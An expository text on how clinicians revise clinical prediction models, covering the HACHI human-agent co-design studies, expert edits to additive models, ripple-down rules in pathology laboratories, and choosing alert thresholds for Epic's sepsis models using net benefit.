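HACHI (Human+Agent Co-design for Healthcare Instruments), a framework from the University of California, San Francisco, lets a team add inputs that the model lacks and repair the training data, neither of which is possible by redrawing a curve. In *Human-AI co-design for clinical prediction models*, Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent build models from a handful of yes-or-no questions about clinical notes, such as whether the note mentions the patient having altered mental status. The formula is the additive one above, except that each curve is replaced by a single weight, which is added only if the answer is yes.

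The agent works in a loop:

1. A language model reads every note and lists its key phrases.
2. A statistics program finds the phrases that best predict the outcome, beyond what the current questions already capture.
3. The language model uses these phrases and its general medical knowledge to propose new questions.
4. The language model answers each proposed question for every note. The software refits the model with each candidate in place of one existing question, and keeps the best candidate if it improves the AUC on held-back patients.

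After ten passes the agent stops and the team reviews the results on a web page. The page shows the questions and their weights, the language model's answers for individual patients, and the patients whose outcomes the learned model predicted incorrectly. Clinicians and data scientists discuss these, the data scientists turn the comments into new prompts (or new code, or a cleaner dataset), and the agent starts again.

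The first test concerned children who came to an emergency department after a blow to the head. Doctors want to find brain injuries without giving every child a CT scan, because the radiation can cause cancer. A paediatric emergency doctor, a data analyst and three data scientists took records of 400 children with a brain injury and 400 without from two hospitals, one in Oakland and one at Mission Bay in San Francisco. They asked for a model with five questions.

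| Round | Questions in the model | AUC | The team's objection | Change for the next round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Loss of consciousness, brain bleed, neurological event, coma score mentioned, seizure-free | 0.92 | Doctors usually learn of a bleed only from the scan. Mention of a coma score reflects how staff write notes. | Remove children with an existing diagnosis or scan result. Ask about the patient, not the note. |
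| 2 | Loss of consciousness, normal coma score at age 2 or over, convulsions, altered mental status, intact cranial nerves | 0.90 | A normal coma score raised the predicted risk. | Accept a question only if its weight has the sign that the language model expects. |
| 3 | Loss of consciousness, past mild brain injury, swelling at the back of the head, vision changes, intact memory | 0.90 | The AUC was 0.93 in Oakland but 0.71 at Mission Bay. | Give the two hospitals equal weight. |
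| 4 | Unconsciousness, altered mental status, headache, head trauma, normal gait | 0.91 | None: the team stopped here. | |

The "brain bleed" question is an example of data leakage, in which a model uses information that nobody would have when the prediction is made. Some children had arrived from another hospital with a diagnosis or scan result, and some notes mentioned results despite a filter on their timestamps. After the team removed these children, 304 of the 400 cases remained, and the AUC of the round 1 model fell from 0.92 to 0.88. The feedback rounds then raised the AUC by 0.03, a modest gain for a dataset this small. The team achieved more by recognising that the highest score in the table was inflated and removing a question that doctors can seldom answer before a scan.

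The final model also did better than PECARN, the most widely used rule for these children, which had an AUC of 0.75 on the same notes. At thresholds that caught at least nine in ten injuries, the final model's specificity was 81% and PECARN's was 56%. HACHI had an advantage in this comparison because its model learned from these hospitals' own patients. The specificity estimates are also imprecise, with 95% intervals of 55% to 88% for the final model and 0% to 61% for PECARN (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026, preprint).

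The second test was to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, within seven days of general surgery. An anaesthetist, an analyst and two data scientists used preoperative notes from 800 patients who developed it and 800 who didn't, and asked for ten questions. The first model had an AUC of 0.60. The default prompt had limited the agent to characteristics of the patient, but the type of operation often matters more. The team told the agent to consider the surgery too, and the anaesthetist suggested some risk factors as examples. The AUC rose to 0.70.

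The clinicians then rejected several questions as too vague, because two doctors might answer them differently for the same patient. One second-round question was whether the surgery was "high-risk". For the third round, the team required every question to include examples. The agent's new question about surgery included two, a major abdominal operation and an expected loss of more than 500 mL of blood. The examples make the question clearer but don't settle which other surgeries count, so a developer would need an exact list before turning it into a rule.

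The third model had an AUC of 0.73. At a threshold low enough to catch 92% of the kidney injuries, its specificity was only 31%, so about seven in ten unaffected patients would also trigger an alert.

The team spent one to two hours reviewing each round. UCSF's *How new AI framework can help doctors build better tools* (2026) reports three or four rounds, totaling under eight hours, for a process that often takes months. That total seems to cover only the review, not the work of assembling the data. The university still planned to test the models in real clinical settings. A language model answered the questions from notes during training, but Feng and colleagues expect clinicians to answer them at the bedside, and this difference may matter in those tests.

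### How far one edit reaches

When a team redraws a curve, a patient's log odds change by the difference between the old and new curves at that patient's value, and everyone outside the edited stretch keeps the same score. The team can therefore calculate the effects exactly, which is why GAM Changer could list the 28 patients affected by the over-100 edit. But teams can overlook the terms for pairs of inputs that many additive models also include, such as age combined with cancer in the model Caruana and colleagues built. Redrawing the age curve leaves these terms unchanged.

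A new instruction to an agent changes much more of the model. Between rounds 3 and 4 of the brain injury test, the team's only change was to weight the two hospitals equally. Four of the five questions changed, although nobody had objected to them. The weight for loss of consciousness fell from 4.34 to 1.58, so a "yes" multiplied the odds of injury by about 5 instead of about 77. Altered mental status, which had disappeared in round 3, came back.

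The instruction may not have caused all of this, because the agent's results also vary by chance. The software splits the patients at random, and the language model doesn't always give the same answer. Feng and colleagues ran the agent several times in parallel for this reason. A team that compares only one run before an instruction with one run after it can't tell how much of the difference the instruction caused.

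Users of HACHI can't directly reword an individual question. Sivaraman, Vossler and colleagues (2026), who include members of the HACHI team, list this as a limitation in *More Than "Means to an End"* and suggest that direct editing would allow more precise feedback. A developer could still change one weight by hand after the agent has finished, and that edit would be as predictable as one in GAM Changer.

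This suggests that re-instruction suits the design stage, when the model may lack an important input or the data may contain a leak. For a model already in use, a small manual change or an exception for the affected patients is safer. If the team does re-instruct the agent, the team should review the result as a new model, however small the instruction.

### When an expert's edit makes a model worse

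When an expert removes an effect from one input, it can remain in a correlated input. The pneumonia data also recorded wheezing and chronic lung disease, which are common in people with asthma. Setting the asthma value to zero does not change the curves for those inputs, and the curve for chronic lung disease also lowered the predicted risk. The model would therefore still underestimate the risk for a patient with both asthma and chronic lung disease.

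Deleting the asthma input and retraining the model can be worse, because it can spread the error to patients without asthma. Suppose that 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die and 11% of those without it, that wheezing makes no further difference, and that half of the wheezing patients have asthma. Overall, 8% of wheezing patients die, so a model retrained without the asthma input would give all of them a risk of 8%. That is too low for those without asthma, who never received the special care and whose real risk is 11%. Keeping the asthma input during training and setting its value to zero afterwards avoids this.

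The HACHI team handled its leak well by removing the children who already had a diagnosis from the data, which dealt with the cause. If the team had only banned the question about brain bleeds, the agent could have found another sign of an existing diagnosis, such as a mention of the transfer.

Their next correction, requiring the expected sign for a normal coma score, is more doubtful. A normal score should not raise the risk of brain injury, but the wrong sign may have come from a problem in the data or from overlap between questions. The correction changed the sign without explaining why it was wrong. The round 3 model looked medically sensible but still did poorly at Mission Bay.

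Developers usually judge an edit by whether it improves accuracy on patients held back from training. Those patients came from the same hospitals, and the ones with asthma had also gone to intensive care, so the test data has the same bias as the training data. Caruana (2022) points out in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that a model therefore scores better on the test if it predicts low risk for patients with asthma. Correcting the asthma effect should make the score slightly worse. Caruana adds that the uncorrected model would suit a health insurer, who wants to know what will happen under ordinary care.

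The live metrics in GAM Changer have the same weakness. In the pneumonia session, the group even calculated them on patients from the training data. Wang and colleagues accept that accuracy is a secondary measure and use the panel mainly to catch accidents. But an editor can't learn much from a small drop in accuracy, because it could mean either that the edit removed a dangerous bias or that the model was right and the expert was wrong.

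**Mistaken beliefs.** Experts are sometimes wrong, as the intensive care clinicians in the previous section were about most of the rules they disputed. The review *Potential Applications and Ethical Considerations for Artificial Intelligence in Traumatic Brain Injury* describes a study of 104 patients in which models using inputs chosen by experts had an AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.78 for inputs chosen by machine learning. That study was small and concerned the choice of inputs, not edits to a finished model. The pneumonia edit for people over 100 could also be a mistake, if the few who live that long really are hardier. *GAM CHANGER* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) reports that the dip in predicted risk at that age also appeared in two other types of model trained on the same data. The dip is therefore not an artifact of the additive model, though it could still be peculiar to the patients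 in that data.

Experts can also misread the data. In the pneumonia records, 91% of patients had a heart rate of zero, which meant that the rate was normal or that nobody had measured it. An editor who took the zero literally and raised the risk assigned to it would have raised the predicted risk of nearly every patient.

Some edits reflect a preference more than a belief. The physician in the sepsis session set a high risk for children with very low blood pressure readings, knowing that many of these readings were probably errors, because a false alarm seemed better than a missed case. That is reasonable for one edit, but many such edits could cause alert fatigue, so a team should check their total effect on the number of alerts as well as each edit.

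Different editors would also produce different models. Wang and colleagues gave seven data scientists a model of loan repayment that scored people with almost no debt as less likely to repay. Five thought this pattern made sense, but two of those five removed it, for different reasons. One of the two worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want".

### Evidence from new patients

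Very few studies have measured whether expert edits improve a model's predictions for new patients. Wang and colleagues planned to follow their edited sepsis model in a large hospital, but their paper reports only the editing sessions and a usability study. Kang, Chiu and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Towards Model-informed Precision Dosing with Expert-in-the-loop Machine Learning* that kidney specialists edit learned dosing rules before each retraining. They set aside later records for testing, but the errors they report for six types of model predate any expert edits.

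In *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model* (2022), Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues trained an additive model on 15,589 intensive care stays in Münster, Germany, to predict which patients would return to intensive care or die within three days of leaving it. Two senior physicians and the model's developer then went through the model's curves and removed those they found problematic.

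On recent patients held back from training, a version with 80 curves had an AUC of 0.681 before the inspection, and the final model had 0.680. On a second measure, which is more sensitive to false alarms when the outcome is rare, the score fell from 0.130 to 0.119, well within the random variation. Between the two versions, the team had also considered curves for pairs of inputs, so the removals may not explain the whole difference. The physicians' edits therefore seem to have reduced accuracy very little, but they didn't improve it. Hegselmann and colleagues also used data from an American hospital, but they retrained the model there, so that test didn't evaluate the edited curves.

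The kidney study has the most favourable figures. Feng and colleagues tested the models from all three rounds on patients from April to December 2024, after the training period. The AUC was 0.61 for the first model, 0.77 for the second and 0.76 for the third. Telling the agent to consider surgery clearly helped. Making the questions more precise did not improve accuracy, but its main purpose was to make doctors' answers more consistent, and nobody measured whether it did. The study also lacked a comparison in which the agent revised its own instructions for the same number of rounds, so some of the gain might have been possible without clinicians. Sivaraman and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit of involving experts is still hard to quantify.

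Testing on new patients would not show which model is safer for pneumonia patients with asthma. As long as doctors keep sending these patients to intensive care, they will keep surviving, and the unedited model will look more accurate than the corrected one. The unedited model's error would show only after the hospital followed its advice. A safer test would use records from hospitals that treated such patients differently. Similarly, in the intensive care study from the previous section, dropping disputed rules showed a benefit only after the data changed.

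## Adding exceptions instead of rewriting rules

A clinician who rewrites a faulty rule can break it for patients it used to handle correctly. Ripple-down rules, which pathologists have used since the early 1990s, lower that risk. The clinician leaves the faulty rule as it is and attaches an exception, which the software checks only when the faulty rule applies, so the output stays the same for patients who don't meet that rule's condition.

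The method was a response to problems with GARVAN-ES1, an older program for interpreting thyroid tests. Researchers at the Garvan Institute in Sydney had built it and found it hard to maintain, according to *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*. In *Ripple down rules*, Compton, Edwards and colleagues (1992) describe the remedy as using knowledge only in the context in which the expert supplied it. When an expert explains why a comment is wrong, the explanation usually concerns the patient at hand and may be false as a general rule.

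### Two corrections to a thyroid comment

Pathologists add comments to laboratory results to help the doctor who ordered the test. Suppose a laboratory measures TSH, a hormone that rises when the thyroid gland is underactive. Its first rule adds the comment "Suggests an underactive thyroid" whenever TSH is above 6. The pathologist wrote this rule for patient A, and the software stores A's results with the rule as a cornerstone case.

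| Patient | TSH | Doctor's note | Comment the system gave | Comment the pathologist wanted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20 | "Weight gain" | None | Suggests an underactive thyroid |
| B | 6.5 | "Tired, check thyroid" | Suggests an underactive thyroid | Borderline, repeat the test |
| C | 7.2 | "Thyroid disease, on thyroxine" | Borderline, repeat the test | Thyroxine dose may be too low |

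The pathologist looks for something that separates patient B from patient A and chooses "TSH below 8". The software checks the new exception against A, who keeps the old comment because A's TSH is 20. It then adds the exception and stores B as a second cornerstone case.

Patient C takes thyroxine tablets to replace the missing thyroid hormone. The borderline comment is wrong for C, so the pathologist attaches a second exception to the first. The pathologist's first attempt is "the note contains 'thyroid'". That is true of C, but it is also true of B, so the software displays B's record and asks whether B should get the new comment too. B takes no thyroxine, so the pathologist refuses and changes the condition to "the note contains 'thyroxine'". The rule now reads:

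```
IF TSH is above 6 THEN "Suggests an underactive thyroid"
    EXCEPT IF TSH is below 8 THEN "Borderline, repeat the test"
        EXCEPT IF the note contains "thyroxine" THEN "Thyroxine dose may be too low"
```

Commercial software works similarly. RippleDown requires the user to go through every stored case that a new rule would affect and either apply the change to it or add a condition that excludes it (Pacific Knowledge Systems, *RippleDown User Guide*, 2019). A list beside the rule shows the current patient's values and those of the patient in the stored case, with the differences in bold.

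The earliest version of ripple-down rules compared a new patient with only one stored case and allowed one conclusion per patient. In *An Implementation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, Preston, Compton and colleagues describe a later version that can give several comments at once and checks a new rule against all the stored cases that could reach it. They report that experts usually needed to look at only two or three cases to make the rule precise enough. Experts can also add an exception with no comment, which only silences the faulty rule, or add a new rule where a comment is missing. *Human-Centric Goal Reasoning with Ripple-Down Rules* (2024) uses the same two repairs, an exception for a rule that is too general and an "else" for a gap, to correct software agents in a rescue scenario.

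The thyroid rule still has two faults. A patient on thyroxine with a TSH of 20 gets the first comment because the software never reaches the thyroxine exception, which sits under the borderline one. The pathologist would have to enter the same knowledge again higher up, a limitation that Compton, Edwards and colleagues acknowledged in 1992. The second fault is that a patient with a TSH of 7 whose note reads "stopped thyroxine last year" would get the comment about the dose. This is harder to notice because no stored case looks like this one, so the software had nothing to show the pathologist. Preston and colleagues state that the check protects earlier performance only on the stored cases.

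### Years of use in laboratories

The first large system, PEIRS, ran at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. A trainee chemical pathologist built about 2,000 rules, adding all but the first 200 or so while the system was in routine use. PEIRS wrote comments for about 100 of the laboratory's roughly 500 daily reports, and a pathologist checked the comments. Its use ended because the hospital bought a new information system that couldn't send cases to PEIRS or receive its comments.

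Pacific Knowledge Systems, a company that members of the PEIRS group helped found, turned the method into a product called Labwizard and later RippleDown. Compton, Peters and colleagues (2006) reported in *Experience with Ripple-Down Rules* that pathologists added more than 16,000 rules over 29 months, while the system interpreted six million cases. Each rule took 77 seconds on average, or about 340 hours in total and 12 hours a month. In the later months, pathologists edited fewer than 1.5% of the reports.

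These figures are impressive, but the authors had a financial interest in the product. Also, a report counted as "accurate" if the pathologist was satisfied with it. This is a sensible test of whether the software reproduces a pathologist's advice, but it can't show whether the advice was right or helped any patients.

The 77 seconds doesn't include the time pathologists spend reading the report, disagreeing with it and noticing the result that makes the difference, all of which happens before they open the rule editor. Once there, they only have to select that result and deal with any stored cases. The speed seems to last. Compton, Peters and colleagues, in *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition*, found from the company's logs that experts kept adding rules for years, and did so quickly however large or old the rule base was. For one rule base that grew to 3,000 rules over eight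 years, the work took about 28 hours in the first year and about 10 hours or less in each later year.

Experts using the same tool on the same material can build very different rule bases. Of two laboratories that covered the same sub-domain, one had about 9,300 rules and the other about 1,000. The counts don't show which laboratory gave better advice, since one may have wanted finely tailored comments while the other was content with general ones. But a rule base that depends this much on one laboratory's preferences is unsuitable for copying to another hospital without review, and an AI system that learned from it would learn those preferences as well as the medical knowledge.

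### Releasing comments that nobody has read

A laboratory with thousands of reports a day can't have a pathologist read them all. RippleDown lets the pathologist set a release level for each type of report, based on how often reviewers have had to correct it. At a level of 90%, the software sends out 90% of these reports immediately and holds a random 10% for a person to check. A report with a comment or combination of comments that the system has never given before always goes to a person first. Pacific Knowledge Systems advises against levels above about 95%, so that some reports of every type are still reviewed.

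Sampling finds common errors sooner than rare ones. At a level of 95%, a reviewer sees one wrong report in twenty, so on average 19 wrong reports go out before anyone sees the first. If a laboratory gives a comment 2,000 times a month and it is wrong 1% of the time, there is a 36% chance that none of that month's 20 errors turns up in the sample. That may be acceptable for a harmless comment, but it probably isn't for one that could lead a doctor to stop a drug, so the level for that comment should be lower.

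*Auto-Validation with RippleDown* (Compton, 2013), a company white paper about its own product, covers 7.5 million reports from 12 laboratories between April and September 2011. The software released 85.4% of them unread. Reviewers changed 9.7% of the remaining 1.1 million, or about 1.5% of all reports. Compton concludes that the software gave appropriate advice in 98.5% of cases.

That conclusion counts every unread report as correct. The unread reports were probably better than the others, since laboratories release only what they trust, but these figures can't show how much better. The edit rate among randomly checked reports estimates the error rate among unread reports of the same type, but Compton's totals mix these random checks with reports that always went to a person.

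The edit rate is a rough measure of error. Some trainees reworded comments to suit their own style, and some "edits" only deleted a note meant for laboratory staff. Pathologists wrote a new rule for just 3.5% of the reports that reviewers changed. In one rule base, edits rose when the share of reports released unread reached about half, and the pathologists added 43 rules. Edits then fell to zero without any more rules. Compton suggests that the staff had decided their small changes weren't worth making, but edits would also have fallen if reviewers had stopped reading carefully.

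Experts also disagree about which reports someone needs to read before release. Compton describes a study of another system in which seven experts looked at the same 591 blood reports. The most cautious expert would have released 75% of them unread, and the least cautious 95%.

Even if the software holds back new comments, an unusual patient can trigger a familiar one, and the software may then release a report on a kind of case the pathologist has never considered. Pacific Knowledge Systems warns about this and tells users to review a representative sample regularly. Compton, Preston and colleagues tried a more direct safeguard in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*. Their software issued a warning if any of a patient's values fell outside the range seen in earlier patients who had followed the same path through the rules. In a laboratory with some months of experience,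 a TSH of 300 might trigger the warning, but the note about stopping thyroxine would not, because that patient's values are ordinary.

### Exceptions written by a language model

The check against stored cases works the same way whoever wrote the exception, so a language model could draft one for a clinician to review. Researchers were trying to combine the method with machine learning by 2005, when Singh and Compton published a paper on using machine-learned rules with expert ones to find a type of lung damage on scans (*Publications, Paul Compton*). More recent systems use language models to make similar repairs, but with weaker checks.

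In *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026), one language model diagnoses why a plain-language rule was too broad, and another adds exceptions and examples to it. In *RIMRULE* (2026), a language model turns a software agent's mistakes into short "if, then" rules, and each proposed rule has to improve the agent's performance on the query the agent got wrong. The condition "the note contains 'thyroid'" would have passed a test like that because it gave patient C the right comment, and its fault showed only with patient B.

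*RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) comes closer to what a hospital would need. It uses a language model to write text-matching rules that find personal information in court decisions. The model then patches the rules in response to errors or human feedback, and ordinary software runs them. RuleChef keeps a patch only if it doesn't lower the overall score on held-back examples, or if it makes the matches more precise. For items with a regular format, such as dates and case numbers, rules written in one pass scored 74.2 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines missed items and false matches. Repeated patching without this check lowered the score to 63.2, while patching with it raised the score to 83.5.

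The team also tested human feedback. One rule for quantities kept matching case numbers such as 1432/03, and a single sentence telling the language model never to do this raised the score for quantities from 5.7 to 35.6. The repair, which included feedback on two other rules, took 92 seconds. The feedback didn't concern dates or demographic details. The score for dates stayed the same, but the score for demographic details fell from 40.4 to 37.7. The repair may not have caused this fall, since scores vary by about 3 points between runs. But it could have, because the method lets the language model change or delete existing rules as well as add new ones.

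Kovács and colleagues didn't test RuleChef on medical rules, and its filter would be too lenient for them because it would accept a patch that corrects ten patients and harms one, since the average improves. Ripple-down rules would show the pathologist the harmed patient's case, if it was stored. In a sensible combination, the language model would draft the exception, and the software would attach it to the faulty rule without changing the others and show a clinician every stored case whose output would change.

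The clinician would need longer than 77 seconds, though, because a language model would have chosen the exception's condition, and the clinician would have to work out whether it is the real reason the comment was wrong or just happens to fit. The difference can matter a lot on new data. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* describes an IBM project to clean up Indian street addresses, in which expert-written exceptions and two machine-learning methods did about equally well on addresses from the region that supplied the training data. The expert-written exceptions did much better on addresses from all over India, presumably because the experts understood what an address is.

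Ripple-down rules also depend on someone noticing the error and knowing the right answer. A pathologist can usually judge a comment by reading it next to the results, but a nurse who gets a sepsis warning may not learn for hours whether it was correct, and may never notice when a warning is missing. So the method suits proposals that an expert can judge immediately, such as the exception for antibiotic eye drops, much better than predictions of who will become ill.

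The stored cases, called cornerstone cases, are also a biased sample. The software stores a patient's case only when an expert adds a rule, so the collection has many patients the system once handled badly and few of the ordinary patients it has always handled well. A bad exception could affect many of those ordinary patients without changing the result for any cornerstone case. To catch such errors, a hospital would need to add typical patients as regression cases.

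As exceptions accumulate, it also becomes harder to see what a change to a rule will affect. Suppose the laboratory buys a new analyser and the pathologist lowers the first threshold from 6 to 5. The borderline exception and the thyroxine exception beneath it now cover results from 5 to 8, although the pathologist wrote both for results from 6 to 8. This is easy to see in three lines of rules but impossible to see in 9,300, and an AI system that drafts exceptions in seconds would reach that number much sooner than a pathologist. A long list of exceptions under one rule is a good sign that the rule needs rewriting, and the cases stored with those exceptions can be used to test the new version.

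Exceptions work least well with a learned risk score. A hospital can add an exception to the rule that uses the score, for example to suppress the sepsis warning for a certain group of patients, without changing anyone else's warnings. But if developers later retrain the model, any patient's score can change, and the exceptions may no longer suit the patients they apply to. Re-running the stored cases would reveal some of the resulting problems, but the clinician couldn't fix them inside the model by narrowing a condition, because the score doesn't come from written conditions.

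## What happens when an alert threshold is moved

A team that can't repair a learned risk score with exceptions can still change the threshold at which the rule acts on it. The edit replaces only one number, but it changes how many false alarms the hospital accepts to find one more patient with sepsis. Accuracy figures aren't enough to choose this tradeoff, because someone has to judge how much good a correct warning does and how much harm a false one does.

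### When acting is worth it

Let B be the benefit of acting on a patient who has sepsis, and H the harm of acting on one who doesn't. The harm includes the nurse's time, blood tests and sometimes antibiotics that the patient didn't need. If the probability of sepsis is p, acting does more good than harm on average when:

p × B > (1 − p) × H

Solving for p gives p > H / (H + B). The value on the right is the threshold probability, t:

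t = H / (H + B)

If acting on a real case does nine times as much good as a false alarm does harm, t is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. Few people could put numbers on H and B, but many could say how many false alarms they would accept. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer. That doctor's threshold probability is 10%, which implies that the doctor considers missing such a cancer nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy.

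A more effective treatment lowers t, the risk above which treatment is worthwhile. Suppose a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth, but 1% of the people who take it have a side effect as bad as a heart attack. The drug is worth taking if the risk of a heart attack is above 10%, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If it cut the risk by a fifth, with the same rate of side effects, it would be worth taking above 5%.

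The threshold probability usually differs from the number the builder enters. The hypothetical sepsis rule fires at a score of 25, but that doesn't mean a 25% chance of sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, caution that a score of 60 from Epic's current model does not mean a 60% risk. A hospital that settles on a t of 10% therefore can't just enter 10. It has to look at its own patients' outcomes at each score.

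### The sepsis rule at two thresholds

Net benefit is a way to compare thresholds once the hospital has chosen t:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of true alerts, FP is the number of false alerts and n is the number of patients. The last factor, t/(1 − t), equals H/B. Vickers and colleagues compare it to an exchange rate because it converts false alerts into the same unit as cases found.

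Suppose the hypothetical rule covers 10,000 patients, 500 of whom have sepsis, and the hospital is choosing between a low and a high threshold. The last three rows show net benefit multiplied by 10,000, which is the number of sepsis cases an alert with no false alarms would have to find to have the same net benefit.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
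| Specificity | 85% | 95% |
| Cases found | 400 | 300 |
| False alarms | 1,425 | 475 |
| Net benefit × 10,000 if t = 5% | 325 | 275 |
| Net benefit × 10,000 if t = 10% | 242 | 247 |
| Net benefit × 10,000 if t = 20% | 44 | 181 |

Moving from the low threshold to the high one misses 100 more cases and removes 950 false alarms. The low threshold is therefore better only if finding one more case is worth more than avoiding 9.5 false alarms, which is true when t is below about 9.5%.

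The edit affects only the 1,050 patients who trigger the alert at the low threshold but not at the high one, so their risk is the figure to compare with t. Of these patients, 100 (9.5%) have sepsis, which is slightly below a t of 10%. A committee could easily miss this by looking at positive predictive value, because 22% of all alerts at the low threshold are correct.

The AUC does not help either, because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every prediction by ten would leave the AUC unchanged, but a man with a 40% risk of aggressive cancer would hear that his risk was 4% and probably decline the biopsy.

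In a consultation, the threshold t can vary with the patient. Someone with young children may want a biopsy at a level of risk that an older patient would accept without one. An alert for a whole hospital usually has one threshold, so whoever sets it makes that choice for everyone. Raising it spares nurses and some patients from false alarms, but the harm falls on other patients, whose sepsis the rule misses. A developer who raises the threshold to "reduce noise" has made an ethical decision, probably without meaning to, so even a one-number edit needs an approver.

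How useful B is also depends on what clinicians already know. If they had already begun treating half of the 100 extra patients, there would be 19 false alarms for each useful extra alert instead of 9.5.

### Epic's first model at a threshold of 6

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018 and recommended a threshold of 6. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019, 2,552 of them with sepsis. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 (about one in eight) involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, 67% of the total.

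Clinicians had already given all but 183 of those 843 patients antibiotics promptly. If the alert could help only those 183, there were about 37 other alerts for each useful one.

Epic's sepsis prediction tool had an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis, based on billing codes. The researcher thought that definition was too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients.

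Two county emergency departments in Houston used the same threshold in 2023. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, found that the alert fired in 7,183 of 145,885 visits. Sepsis followed within six hours in 550 of them, so there were about 12 false alarms for every true one. If sepsis at any time during the hospital stay counts, 2,253 alerts (31%) were correct. But half of those came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero.

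The threshold of 6 flagged 18% of stays in Michigan and 5% of visits in Houston. The Houston figure is lower partly because it includes people the emergency department treated and sent home. Even so, a hospital that copied another's threshold could not have predicted how many alerts its staff would get.

Raising the threshold would have removed some false alarms and delayed some true ones, because a worsening patient takes longer to reach a higher score. Epic made this point to Becker's Hospital Review when another study criticised the model's timeliness. The company said that each hospital chooses its own threshold and that the study had used one several points higher than most Epic customers did.

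The number of alerts can also change when the threshold stays the same. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared two weeks of alerts, one three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case and the other three weeks after it. The study used a fixed threshold of 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day. The number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

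Many of the alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker on average, but the study didn't measure accuracy. Many hospitals had built their response to a sepsis alert around bacterial infections, so even a correct alert may have prompted the wrong steps for a patient with COVID-19. The University of Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained about how many there were.

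In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) pooled three studies of version 1, covering 11 sites and 922,754 patients. The average AUC was 0.65, ranging from 0.54 to 0.72 across sites. They conclude that each hospital should set its threshold by net benefit for its own use rather than rely on Epic's general guidance.

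Their argument that the threshold performs differently at different sites is weaker than it looks, because both studies they compare took place at the University of Michigan. A threshold of 6 had a positive predictive value of 12% in one study and 8% in the other, although the AUCs were nearly the same. Sepsis was less common in the study with the lower value (4.9% of patients against 6.6%), which explains at least part of the difference. If anything, the difference suggests that a hospital can't rely indefinitely on a threshold it has tested itself.

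The other example is more convincing. Epic also sells an index that predicts death within a year. At a threshold of 45, the index identified 63% of deaths among patients with metastatic cancer at Stanford, but only 23% among people aged 65 or over in another health system.

### The current version

All of those sepsis results concern version 1 of Epic's model. Epic told TechTarget, in *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that the meta-analysis mostly covered its first-generation models and that hospitals can adapt the current sepsis model to their own patients. That reply is fair, because version 2, released in 2022, is a different kind of model, and a study of one version can't show how well the other works. But more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025.

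In a 2026 validation, Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Version 2's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and version 1's ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of version 2's alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% of version 1's.

The four systems had very different experiences of version 2, even though each one in this comparison caught the same share of its cases:

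| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold that catches 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| False alerts per true alert | 6.7 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Median warning, in hours | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |

MetroHealth had the highest specificity but more false alerts per true alert than Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. These figures count each patient once. If every score above the threshold counts as an alert, and a correct alert must come within 12 hours of sepsis, staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one case.

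Lowering the alert threshold would not help some patients with sepsis. Version 2 is unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. They made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Faster blood tests might help these patients.

Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 silently on 198,494 hospital visits at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area health system. The model had a net benefit only at low threshold probabilities, where false alarms matter little. At every threshold, at least half of the alerts were false. The model can therefore support a low-risk, inexpensive response, such as a second look by a nurse, much better than a risky or expensive one.

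The number of false alarms also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same patients and counted 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases. A committee comparing two thresholds should use the same definition for both, or it may mistake a change of definition for an improvement.

### One threshold for different patients

Tuttle and colleagues broke down their version 2 results by age. These patients all had the same threshold of 25. The numbers of cases found and false alarms can be calculated from the published rates.

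| Age | Stays | Sepsis cases | Cases found | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 34 | 7,647 | 54 | 19 | 35% | 99% | about 60 |
| 34 to 69 | 16,485 | 445 | 262 | 59% | 91% | about 1,430 |
| Over 69 | 7,808 | 550 | 369 | 67% | 68% | about 2,340 |

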